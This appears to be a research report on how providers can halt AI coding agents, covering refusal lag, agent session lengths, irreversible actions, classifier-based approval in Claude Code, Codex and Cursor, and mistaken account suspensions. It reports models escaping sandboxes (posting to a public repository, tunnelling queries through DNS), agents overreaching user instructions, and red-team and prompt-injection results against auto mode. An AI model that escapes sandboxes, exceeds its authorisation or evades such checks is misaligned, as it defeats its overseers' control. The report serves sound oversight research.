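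The table also assumes the same *p* for both methods, which probably makes refusal look more effective than it is. Any classifier sometimes flags harmless calls, and if it flags 1% of them, a harmless session of 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A check before execution can block a single call and let the agent try something else, whereas a refusal may end the conversation and a suspension ends every session on the account. A provider therefore has reason to require stronger evidence before it refuses, which lowers *p*. If *p* is 0.1 for refusals and 0.3 for checks, the agent completes a harm that takes ten calls 39% of the time under refusal and 2.8% of the time under the check.

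### A real stop, or a late one

The best argument for calling refusal a real stop is that the agent can't make new decisions without the model. A script left running can't look for another password when the first one fails, or switch to another route when someone blocks the first. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox before it posted results to a public repository. It needed completions throughout that hour, so a lasting refusal at any point before the post would have prevented it. Earlier models had given up at the sandbox. The newer model's persistence made it more troublesome, but also gave the provider more time to act. Refusal also works when a user rewrites the harness to ignore every safety rule, because the user still has to get completions from somewhere.

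However, the most serious harm may not require an agent to run for long. In a single call, often within about a second, an agent can send an email or delete a database that has no backup, and refusing its later calls won't undo that. The provider can't count on reversing the damage either. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's public post, but several people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. If an agent makes a call every 12 seconds, a provider that takes half an hour to act will be too late to prevent any harm that takes about 150 calls or fewer.

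Both arguments can be correct about the same agent, because one is about the steps it has yet to take and the other is about the steps it has already taken. Refusal can prevent a harm only if *N*, the number of calls the harm takes, is greater than *d* + 1, where *d* is the lag in calls. Cutting the lag from 150 calls to five would let the provider prevent many longer harms, but even with no lag, refusing the next call can't prevent a harm that the agent completes in one call.

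## Measurements of how long agents run and what they do that cannot be undone

The calculations above used an invented agent that makes a model call every 12 seconds. In measurements of real coding agents, calls are less frequent on average and very unevenly spaced. The measurements also give a first estimate of how often agents do something irreversible.

### How long a turn lasts

The main study of running times is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It measured them using interactive sessions in Claude Code, where Anthropic can link separate requests into whole sessions. Each measurement ran from when Claude began work until it finished, it asked a question or the user interrupted it.

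The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the user base doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

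The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious tasks.

The provider can refuse any model call within a turn, so it doesn't have to wait for a long turn to end. *TraceLab* covers 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. In its data, the average turn contained 8.8 model calls. The model took 11.5 seconds on average to generate each completion, and the resulting tool calls took another 16.8 seconds. At that pace of one model call about every 28 seconds, a 45-minute turn would contain about 95 calls.

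The median turn in *TraceLab* lasted 38 seconds, close to Anthropic's figure, but very long turns were about ten times as common. One in a hundred turns lasted more than 44 minutes. The developers studied were the researchers themselves, who build computer systems and may give agents longer jobs than most people do. *TraceLab* also counts the time a user takes to answer when Claude Code asks a question through its question tool, so a turn can grow longer while the user is away.

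Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead of minutes. In about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Prompts from users whom Claude rated as experts at the task led to about twelve actions, compared with five for novices. Both of Anthropic's studies leave out non-interactive runs, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. The provider's refusal matters more during those runs because nobody is at the keyboard to press Esc.

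Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses telemetry to measure how long Claude Code runs for customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. The 99th percentile is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94 minutes. The median of one minute is not very informative, because one minute is the shortest length the method can record.

When Jellyfish's researchers examined a few of the longest runs, they found an agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated test-and-release process on another system. The provider's chances to stop such an agent depend on how it waits. If it waits inside a single command, the provider may receive no request for three hours, but if it checks every few minutes, each check needs a new model call.

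### How long a single tool call lasts

Most tool calls finish almost immediately. In *TraceLab*, the median call took 0.3 seconds, and 90% finished within 13.6 seconds. The slowest 1% took more than 3.6 minutes, and some took hours. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of total tool time. Model response times varied much less, with a median of 5.7 seconds and a 99th percentile of 1.4 minutes.

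If a provider decides to refuse at a random moment of tool time, these figures imply a mean wait of roughly two and a half minutes or more before the next model call. The decision has an 85% chance of falling within a tool call that lasts over a minute. Those calls average about six minutes (85% of the 16.8-second average for all tool calls, divided by 4%, their share of all calls), and the average time remaining in one is at least half of that. The mean wait is longer if the slow calls vary much in length.

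The estimate probably overstates the danger, because some of the longest tool calls aren't commands. A call that starts a subagent counts as running until the subagent finishes, but the provider can refuse the model calls that the subagent makes. A call that asks the user a question can stay open for an hour while nothing happens on the machine.

Time spent waiting for approval may also inflate the figures. Codex records both the total time from a tool call to its result and the time its tool runner spent on the call. For the tool that starts shell commands, *TraceLab* counted 98 hours between call and result, but the runner was working for only 34 of them. The researchers suspect that much of the gap was spent waiting for a person or an automatic reviewer to approve the command. A command awaiting approval has done no harm yet, but the harness already has it, so the user could still approve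 it after the provider starts refusing calls.

Codex also handles slow commands differently from Claude Code. It moves them to the background and uses a second tool, `write_stdin`, to wait for them or send them input. That tool accounted for 304 of the 342 hours that Codex's runner reported, at about 18 seconds a call, so the provider gets a request fairly often during a long job. Refusing that request doesn't stop the job, and it removes one way to stop it, because the model also uses `write_stdin` to send Ctrl+C, which interrupts a running command.

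The share of running time that tools take varies a lot between studies:

| Study | What it measured | Tools' share of time |
|---|---|---|
| *TraceLab* | Everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, excluding time between turns | 60% |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) | Local shell commands in three coding benchmarks (sets of test tasks) | 39% |
| *AgentCgroup* (2026), with the open model GLM | Benchmark tasks, excluding setup time | 35% |
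| *AgentCgroup*, with Anthropic's Haiku | Benchmark tasks, excluding setup time | 20% |

Even within *AgentCgroup*'s 144 tasks, the share ranged from 0% to 86%. Benchmarks probably understate the share for everyday work, because their tasks rarely involve waiting for outside services. *ThunderAgent* (2026) reports that tool times are fairly stable on a standard coding benchmark, where the tools are local and lightweight. They become hard to predict when an agent relies on remote services, which have network delays and queues.

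By *TraceLab*'s figures, the model is generating, and the provider can cut it off at once, for only about 40% of a turn.

In *AgentCgroup*, running tests took up 73% of shell time with Haiku and 45% with GLM. Letting a test finish is usually harmless, but a badly written one may change a live database.

### How often an action is irreversible

Anthropic's February study also examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which developers use to build their own agents on Claude. Claude classified each call after reading it along with the instructions and conversation that came before it. Anthropic compared the results with internal data where it could, but its staff could not read the sampled conversations because of privacy rules.

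Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

The figures for oversight are probably too high because, in manual checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, though it was nearly always right when it found no involvement. This error may occur when a conversation contains text written by a person but nobody is steering it, for instance when an agent is moderating users' messages. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

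Although 0.8% sounds small, agents make many calls. If every call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one irreversible action in *n* calls is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.008)^n
```

For 200 calls, the chance is about 80%. The median session in *TraceLab* had 25 tool calls, which gives a chance of 18%. One session in ten had 176 or more, which gives a chance of at least 76%.

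Real calls aren't independent, because agents work in phases. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of about 2 million tool calls by coding agents, found that agents mostly read and search at the start of a turn, then edit files and build the program. The last calls before the agent's reply are most often Git and GitHub commands that save the work or push it to a shared server, so actions with outside effects are likely to cluster late in a turn. Someone can usually reverse a push, but anyone who downloaded the code in the meantime still has it.

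Sessions also differ in purpose. If every session has 200 calls, and one session in ten sends 16 emails while the other nine do nothing irreversible, the overall rate is still 0.8%, but only 10% of sessions contain an irreversible action. If an agent instead publishes its work after every 125 calls, the rate is again 0.8%, but every 200-call session includes at least one publication. The true share of 200-call sessions with an irreversible action could be anywhere between 0.8% and 100%, and Anthropic can't narrow this range from its data because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

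The 0.8% rate covers more than coding agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and the rest came from areas such as customer service, sales and finance, where agents may send messages more often. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that make many small edits, so a sample that counted each agent once might well show a higher share of irreversible actions.

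Whether an action can be undone is separate from how much damage it does. Claude also scored each call for risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2, though a completed trade is hard to reverse. Deploying fixes to live websites scored higher, at 3.6, though a team can often restore the previous version within minutes. If someone is ready to restore the website, a late refusal does little harm there.

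Intent is hard to infer from the data. The group with the highest average risk, 6.0, consisted of calls that built ways to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features. Anthropic believes many of these are security evaluations, but it can't distinguish them from real thefts because the tool calls can be identical. For the same reason, it doesn't know whether the cryptocurrency trades were real or simulated.

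The data also omit harm that occurs outside the session. The classifier works from the request and the conversation before it, so it has no information about what a customer did after receiving a wrong email. Anthropic's June study also couldn't establish whether anyone later used the code that an agent wrote. A faulty script that a company runs a month later would appear in these data as an ordinary file edit.

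The published data from *TraceLab* and Anthropic, even combined, do not show whether irreversible actions tend to be fast or slow. *TraceLab* includes precise times, but its published version leaves out the text of the tool calls to protect privacy. Anthropic published shares of irreversible actions without their durations.

### How fast a provider notices and acts

The published reaction times come from OpenAI and concern its own research and staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes Control Room's 35-second limit for stopping a research job's output. The limit starts at the order to halt, so it excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide whether to stop the job.

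In the September incident in which an agent got online, those earlier stages took far longer. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent working on a training task that involved searching sent questions to an external chatbot through the training environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The job still ran for about two and a half hours more. If the reviewer had immediately ordered a halt and a 35-second stop had worked, the whole response would have taken less than 19 minutes, with most of that time spent on detection.

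The table converts OpenAI's times into model calls at *TraceLab*'s average pace of one call every 28 seconds. The research agents may have worked faster or slower.

| Interval | Time | Model calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring surfaces a concern → alert (target) | Up to 30 minutes | Up to about 64 |
| Highest-priority alert → pause, if staff can't rule out a real problem (target) | 30 minutes | About 64 |
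| Halt order → no more model output | Up to 35 seconds | One or two |
| September incident: behavior begins → detection | Up to 15 minutes | Up to about 32 |
| September incident: detection → human review | 3 minutes | About 6 |
| September incident: alert → job stopped | About 2.5 hours | About 320 |

Control Room adds little to the delay when people have to decide on a halt. Cutting its 35 seconds to zero would prevent one or two calls, while halving a 30-minute alert time would prevent about 32. The 35 seconds matter more when software detects the problem and orders the halt itself, as OpenAI intends for research models that reach the internet.

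None of these times applies to a customer running Codex on a laptop. 日本時事新聞 reports that for publicly released models, OpenAI uses safeguards that block harm immediately and also investigates afterwards. AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying the model, and for cases where the model itself misbehaved. 日本時事新聞 notes that these investigations can gather evidence across several accounts. This helps find a careful attacker who spreads the work out, but an investigation is more likely to stop the next session than the current one.

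Extending the research monitoring to customers would also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, this figure reflects internal research and OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers.

Neither company's published figures show how often a refusal came too late. Anthropic's study of turn lengths doesn't separately count turns that ended because Anthropic refused a call. Its list of common reasons why users interrupt Claude doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from damaging ones. The largest group, 32%, stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections.

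Counting late refusals would require matching the time of each refusal with the time of the harm. For Claude Code, Anthropic could count the tool calls before each refusal, because it can link the requests in a session. It would still need users or other affected people to report which of those calls had done damage.

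## Checks before an action runs, and how they performed in tests

A *check before execution* can stop a tool call that the harness has already received, which refusing the next model call can't do. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) now all have checks in which another model, rather than a person, reviews the action. If the provider can use such a check to stop an agent, it has an option besides refusing the next model call.

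### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In Anthropic's version, called *auto mode*, a second model (the classifier) approves or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on August 14, 2026. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions. Non-interactive runs start in Manual mode. Because nobody can answer during these runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the user has arranged approval in advance.

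Anthropic describes a fixed order for deciding on each tool call, in which the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the call run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit almost any code, such as one covering every Python command.
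2. Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the harness doesn't run it. The model receives the reason and can try another approach.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags a call, the second reasons through the same material more carefully. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations. Hostile text on a web page therefore can't influence it directly, and the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a call. The drawback is that the classifier has less information. If an agent tries to cancel a job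 by number, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

By default, the classifier blocks force pushes (which overwrite shared Git history), releases to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. A user can lift most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. A stricter rule against sending private data to outsiders applies whatever the user asks. The user can also add a restriction by typing something like "don't push", but it can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

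After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier also reviews a subagent's task before the subagent starts and each action it takes while working. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, but by then can only attach a warning to the subagent's report.

### Review on the server

Claude Code originally sent a separate request to the classifier for each tool call under review. Newer versions can have Anthropic's server review tool calls as part of the model call that produces them. The server returns its verdicts with the completion, and the harness applies them.

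If the server's check times out, or the response ends before a verdict arrives, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it normally stops the turn, according to Anthropic's error reference. If the server reports that it doesn't review the session, Claude Code goes back to sending its own classifier requests.

Both arrangements let the provider stop a command whose text the harness already has. In the older arrangement, the classifier request is a model call, and if Anthropic's safeguards refuse it, Claude Code denies the action. An account suspension that takes effect between the completion and the classifier request should also stop the command, because no approval can arrive. Server-side review has no such gap, so if the approval came with the tool call, a later suspension can't stop that command.

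### What skips the review

Many sessions need little or no review. In the test-fixing example from the first section, the agent reads two files, edits one and runs `npm test` twice. Auto mode approves the reads and the edit without the classifier. If the user has a narrow allow rule for `npm test`, the test runs skip the classifier too, so no action in the session is reviewed.

Without such a rule, the classifier reviews `npm test`, but not necessarily the script that the command starts. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, the classifier receives its text in one of the tool calls. If the script was already in the project, Claude Code's own classifier requests leave its text out, because they omit the results of file reads. Caper, a system described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), first runs each shell command in a sandbox that it can restore, and a model then judges what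 the command did. If the model blocks the command, Caper rolls back its effects.

Anthropic exempts edits in the project folder because users can review them with version control. Some files and folders get stricter treatment, including Git's folder, the scripts that run when a terminal opens, and Claude Code's settings. The classifier reviews edits to most of these even when an allow rule covers them.

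Claude Code also skips the classifier for some dangerous deletions and asks the user instead. For example, it asks before letting the agent delete the user's home directory with `rm`. In the terminal, it denies the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. This protection depends on Claude Code recognizing the command, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some.

Users who want more review can turn on the setting `classifyAllShell`, which sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier. Each of these commands then waits for a decision, even if an allow rule would have approved it at once.

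### Dependence on the harness

Even when the review happens on Anthropic's server, the harness on the user's machine blocks rejected tool calls. The harness has both the call and the verdict, and if someone modified it to ignore verdicts, rejected commands would run.

Most users wouldn't need to modify anything to avoid these checks. They can press Shift+Tab to change modes, or start Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips the classifier and nearly all prompts. They can also rewrite the classifier's rules. Replacing the strictest list without keeping its defaults removes the built-in rule against leaking data. Another harness doesn't have to request a review. A company's administrators can block bypass mode in Claude Code, but they can't control a different program that an employee installs.

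The provider can also withhold the tool call itself. This works whatever the harness does, but a false alarm may end the conversation. With auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. Anthropic says that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from its own employees.

Auto mode therefore gives the provider a second way to intervene in real time, but the user also controls it. It works well against accidents, because a user who doesn't want files deleted has little reason to turn it off, but a user who wants to cause harm can do so in seconds.

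### Codex and Cursor

Codex relies more on its sandbox. Actions inside it run without review. The agent asks for permission to go outside it, for instance to reach the network or write to another folder. With Auto-review on, a separate Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In synthetic tests, auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went beyond its instructions.

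According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives tool outputs as well as messages and tool calls, and can run its own read-only checks. This gives it more context than auto mode's classifier, but hostile text in the tool outputs can also reach it. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a retry of a denied action, but the reviewer may deny it again. The code is open source and users can supply their own review policy, so Auto-review depends on the client at least as much as auto mode does.

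Cursor also has a feature called Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a small model that can open files in the project before deciding whether to allow a command, so for `python script.py` it can read the script. It runs in the same stream of messages as the main agent, which avoids an extra round trip. Cursor offers models from several companies, so the maker of the harness, which controls the check, may not be the provider of the model.

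| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, network requests and outside tools | Requests to leave the sandbox and tool calls that need approval | Actions that allow rules or the sandbox don't already cover |
| What the reviewer can use | User messages and tool calls, without outputs | A shortened transcript with outputs, plus read-only checks | The action in context, plus project files |
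| How much it blocks | 0.4% of harmless calls | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| After a block | The agent tries another way; repeated blocks bring back prompts | The agent tries another way; repeated denials end the turn | The agent tries another way; some blocks lead to a prompt |

The percentages don't show which check is strictest, because auto mode's figure covers only harmless calls and each company sends a different selection of actions to its reviewer.

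### How well people review actions

The usual alternative to an automatic check is a person clicking "approve". Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they do object when they have something worth reading.

Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, about a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Among active users of the terminal version, 43% had written allow rules that covered whole programming languages, such as every Python command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found signs of the same habit from outside the company.

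The 2026 paper examines 290 incident reports and counts problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the harness had approved the action automatically, for instance because the user had turned approval prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often it appeared. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often turn on automatic approval, but also more often interrupt the agent. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of reading each request.

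Anthropic tested people and auto mode on the same dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

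The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where person and classifier disagreed, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added very little to auto mode's catch rate. If each tester had also reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, and made the same choices, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%.

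The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who approved fastest.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published the results. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. The results also cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. Still, these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large gap, at least for plainly dangerous commands.

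People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

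The setting was easier in several ways. There were only 18 prompts, and each described an action, such as deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages, in plain language, while a coding agent's prompt may show a long shell command. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless enough that people may have wanted them. For example, nearly nine in ten participants in that group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

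In another group, a model reviewed the actions first. It referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who blocked them only 53.9% of the time. An automatic check that refers every doubtful case to a person is therefore limited by that person's judgment. Auto mode avoids this at first by denying actions without asking the user, but it goes back to asking after repeated blocks, when the agent may be behaving unusually badly.

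### How well auto mode works outside the study

Auto mode's 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. In an earlier Anthropic test of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

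In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or acceptable risk was not (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never reached auto mode's classifier. When a command-line tool was unavailable, for example, agents often edited the files that recorded a system's state instead.

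Even among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues note that their tasks differ from ordinary use, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. In both tests, the classifier was much better at recognizing a destructive command than at deciding whether the user had authorized it.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model scored each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

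These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all six. If they flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. The true difference could also be larger than the published one. Auto mode was also still optional then, so people who chose it may have had different tasks or habits from those who didn't.

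Outside testing has improved the classifier. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, look for harmful actions that auto mode would allow. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the test cases fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these cases with Anthropic, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would on new ones. On a separate set that Anthropic never had, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

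Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a check should block a risky change when the agent introduces it or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. Better detection won't settle this, because blocking early interrupts work that might never have caused harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to block.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file try to take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but the average success rate in bypass mode was only 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the test shows little about what it adds. Attacks on an OpenAI model in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which also keeps the sandbox on. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterward.

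Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. The next independent result was much less favorable. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in 60% to 80% of attempts in small samples. It also reports that Anthropic, in Rehberger's paraphrase, called auto mode a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that in a few cases auto mode blocked the agent from stopping harmful code that was already running.

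### Flags, remote settings and updates

Anthropic can also change how Claude Code behaves without refusing a model call. Claude Code fetches *feature flags*, which are settings on a server that turn parts of a program on or off. Anthropic can also turn off auto mode from its servers, for everyone or for a particular account. Once a session receives notice that auto mode is off, the mode stays off until that session ends. New sessions start in Manual mode while auto mode is unavailable.

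This changes who approves the next action, but it doesn't stop the agent. If the classifier developed a serious fault, Anthropic could return the decisions to users, who approve nearly everything. Flags also reach only the sessions that fetch them, and a user can prevent the fetching by turning off telemetry (the reporting of usage data).

A company's administrators can similarly use settings delivered from a server to forbid auto mode or bypass mode on employees' machines. Since version 2.1.251, a session in auto mode leaves that mode as soon as the ban reaches it. In earlier versions, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended. How soon the ban arrives depends on when the harness next receives its settings.

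These changes affect which later tool calls Claude Code will approve, and on whose authority, but they don't end a command that is already running. A harness could contain code that kills its running commands when a certain flag arrives, but this remote stop would work only in unmodified copies of the harness.

A required update has more force because the provider refuses the old version's next request for the affected model. The refusal takes effect only at that request, so it can't end a running command either. The user can also get around it by choosing a model that still accepts the old version.

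### Sessions on the provider's own machines

In the cloud versions of Claude Code and Codex, the provider can shut down the machine while a command is running. That would also end background processes and any jobs scheduled on the machine, though it could leave a change half-finished.

Hosting also makes checks harder to avoid. Anthropic's cloud sessions ignore settings files that would enable bypass mode, so a setting stored in a project can't silently turn off the reviews.

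| Lever | When it takes effect | Can it end a running command? | Does it need the user's harness to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the next model call | At the next call | No | No |
| Withholding a tool call | Before the harness receives it | No | No |
| Auto mode verdict | Before the reviewed action starts | No | Yes |
| Feature flag or remote setting | When it reaches the harness | Not in the uses described here | Yes |
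| Required update | At the next call to the affected model | No | No |
| Shutting down a hosted machine | When the machine stops | Yes | No; the provider runs the harness |

On a user's own machine, every method in the table that works without cooperation is a way of withholding model output. The provider can do this before a tool call goes out or after the results come back, but it can't force the harness to discard a call it has already received. The word "only" is close to right for a user who has turned the checks off or switched to a harness without them, but it is wrong for an ordinary Claude Code session in auto mode, where the provider can also veto a single command.

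## Account suspensions and mistaken blocks during a session

In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, Hugo Daniel describes how Anthropic suspended his account without warning while he was using Claude Code on a personal project. A model call failed with the message "This organization has been disabled." The "organization" was his own account, for which he paid €220 a month.

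Daniel had two Claude sessions open. In one, Claude was writing a template for CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. In the other, a separate instance followed those instructions on a new project. Whenever that instance made a mistake, Daniel pasted the error into the template session so that Claude would improve the instructions. The instructions grew more insistent, and some were in capital letters.

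He guesses that an automatic detector mistook these instructions for prompt injection. He observed only the error, a credit note for his subscription a couple of days later, and no answer to his appeal or his message to support. This error usually comes from an old API key in the user's settings, but the refund makes that unlikely here. The refund doesn't explain why Anthropic closed the account, and the template may be unrelated, since Anthropic also suspends accounts over their location or breaches of its terms.

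The error came back on an ordinary model call, which suggests that Anthropic checks an organization's status during a session and not only at login. Daniel mentions no damage to his project, and Claude's code was still there until he removed it himself.

### Whole organizations

An employee of an agricultural technology company, who posts on the programmers' forum Hacker News as alpinisme, wrote in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that Anthropic suspended the Claude accounts of everyone at the company in April 2026. Staff woke up to suspension emails on Monday, April 20. Each email offered a form for a personal appeal, so the employee assumed the ban was individual until colleagues discussed the emails on Slack.

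Accounts of the case differ on the number of users and on API access, and the original thread is the best available source on both. The post gives about 70 users, but alpinisme corrected this to 110 a couple of hours later, saying the lower number was out of date. The company had a Team plan and a separate API account, with the same administrators for both. After Anthropic suspended the Team plan, the API keys still worked and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for them. But the administrators could no longer view usage or billing, because Anthropic had blocked their email addresses.

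gentic.news' *Anthropic Bans Entire Organizations Without Warning* (2026), an AI-generated retelling, includes the API account among the suspended ones and then reports that its keys continued working. Only the second statement matches the employee's post.

The employee was still waiting for an answer a day and a half after the suspension, and the thread contains no reply from Anthropic, so the cause is unknown. The employee wondered whether conversations about fertilizer or GPS satellites had triggered it, and assumed that one person's behavior had gotten the whole organization suspended, but nothing confirms either idea.

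This outcome is close to the worst for anyone who wants to stop an agent, because an agent using an API key could have kept running while the people responsible for it could no longer see its usage.

Three days earlier, Anthropic had cut off more than 60 accounts at another company, Belo. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that access returned after 15 hours and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive. Belo's chief executive had complained publicly before then, and it is unclear whether that helped restore access.

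OpenAI has admitted to mistaken suspensions more directly, reporting on its status page that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) dates the incident to June 5 and gives its length as 2 hours 42 minutes. IsDown, another service that tracks outages, lists Codex among the affected products. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a student who lost access that day reports still being locked out after days of emails. Later that month, OpenAI restored another account and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, as its owner reports in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*.

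Other suspensions concern who the customer is or where they live. In *None-US Claude users*, Amir6 describes receiving an email in June 2026 about "suspicious signals" that the account might breach Anthropic's supported-country policy. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification showed a Russian passport* (2026) covers users who lost access after proving their identity with Russian documents. Such a suspension can happen during any session, even if the agent's work is harmless.

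### Google's restrictions on third-party agents

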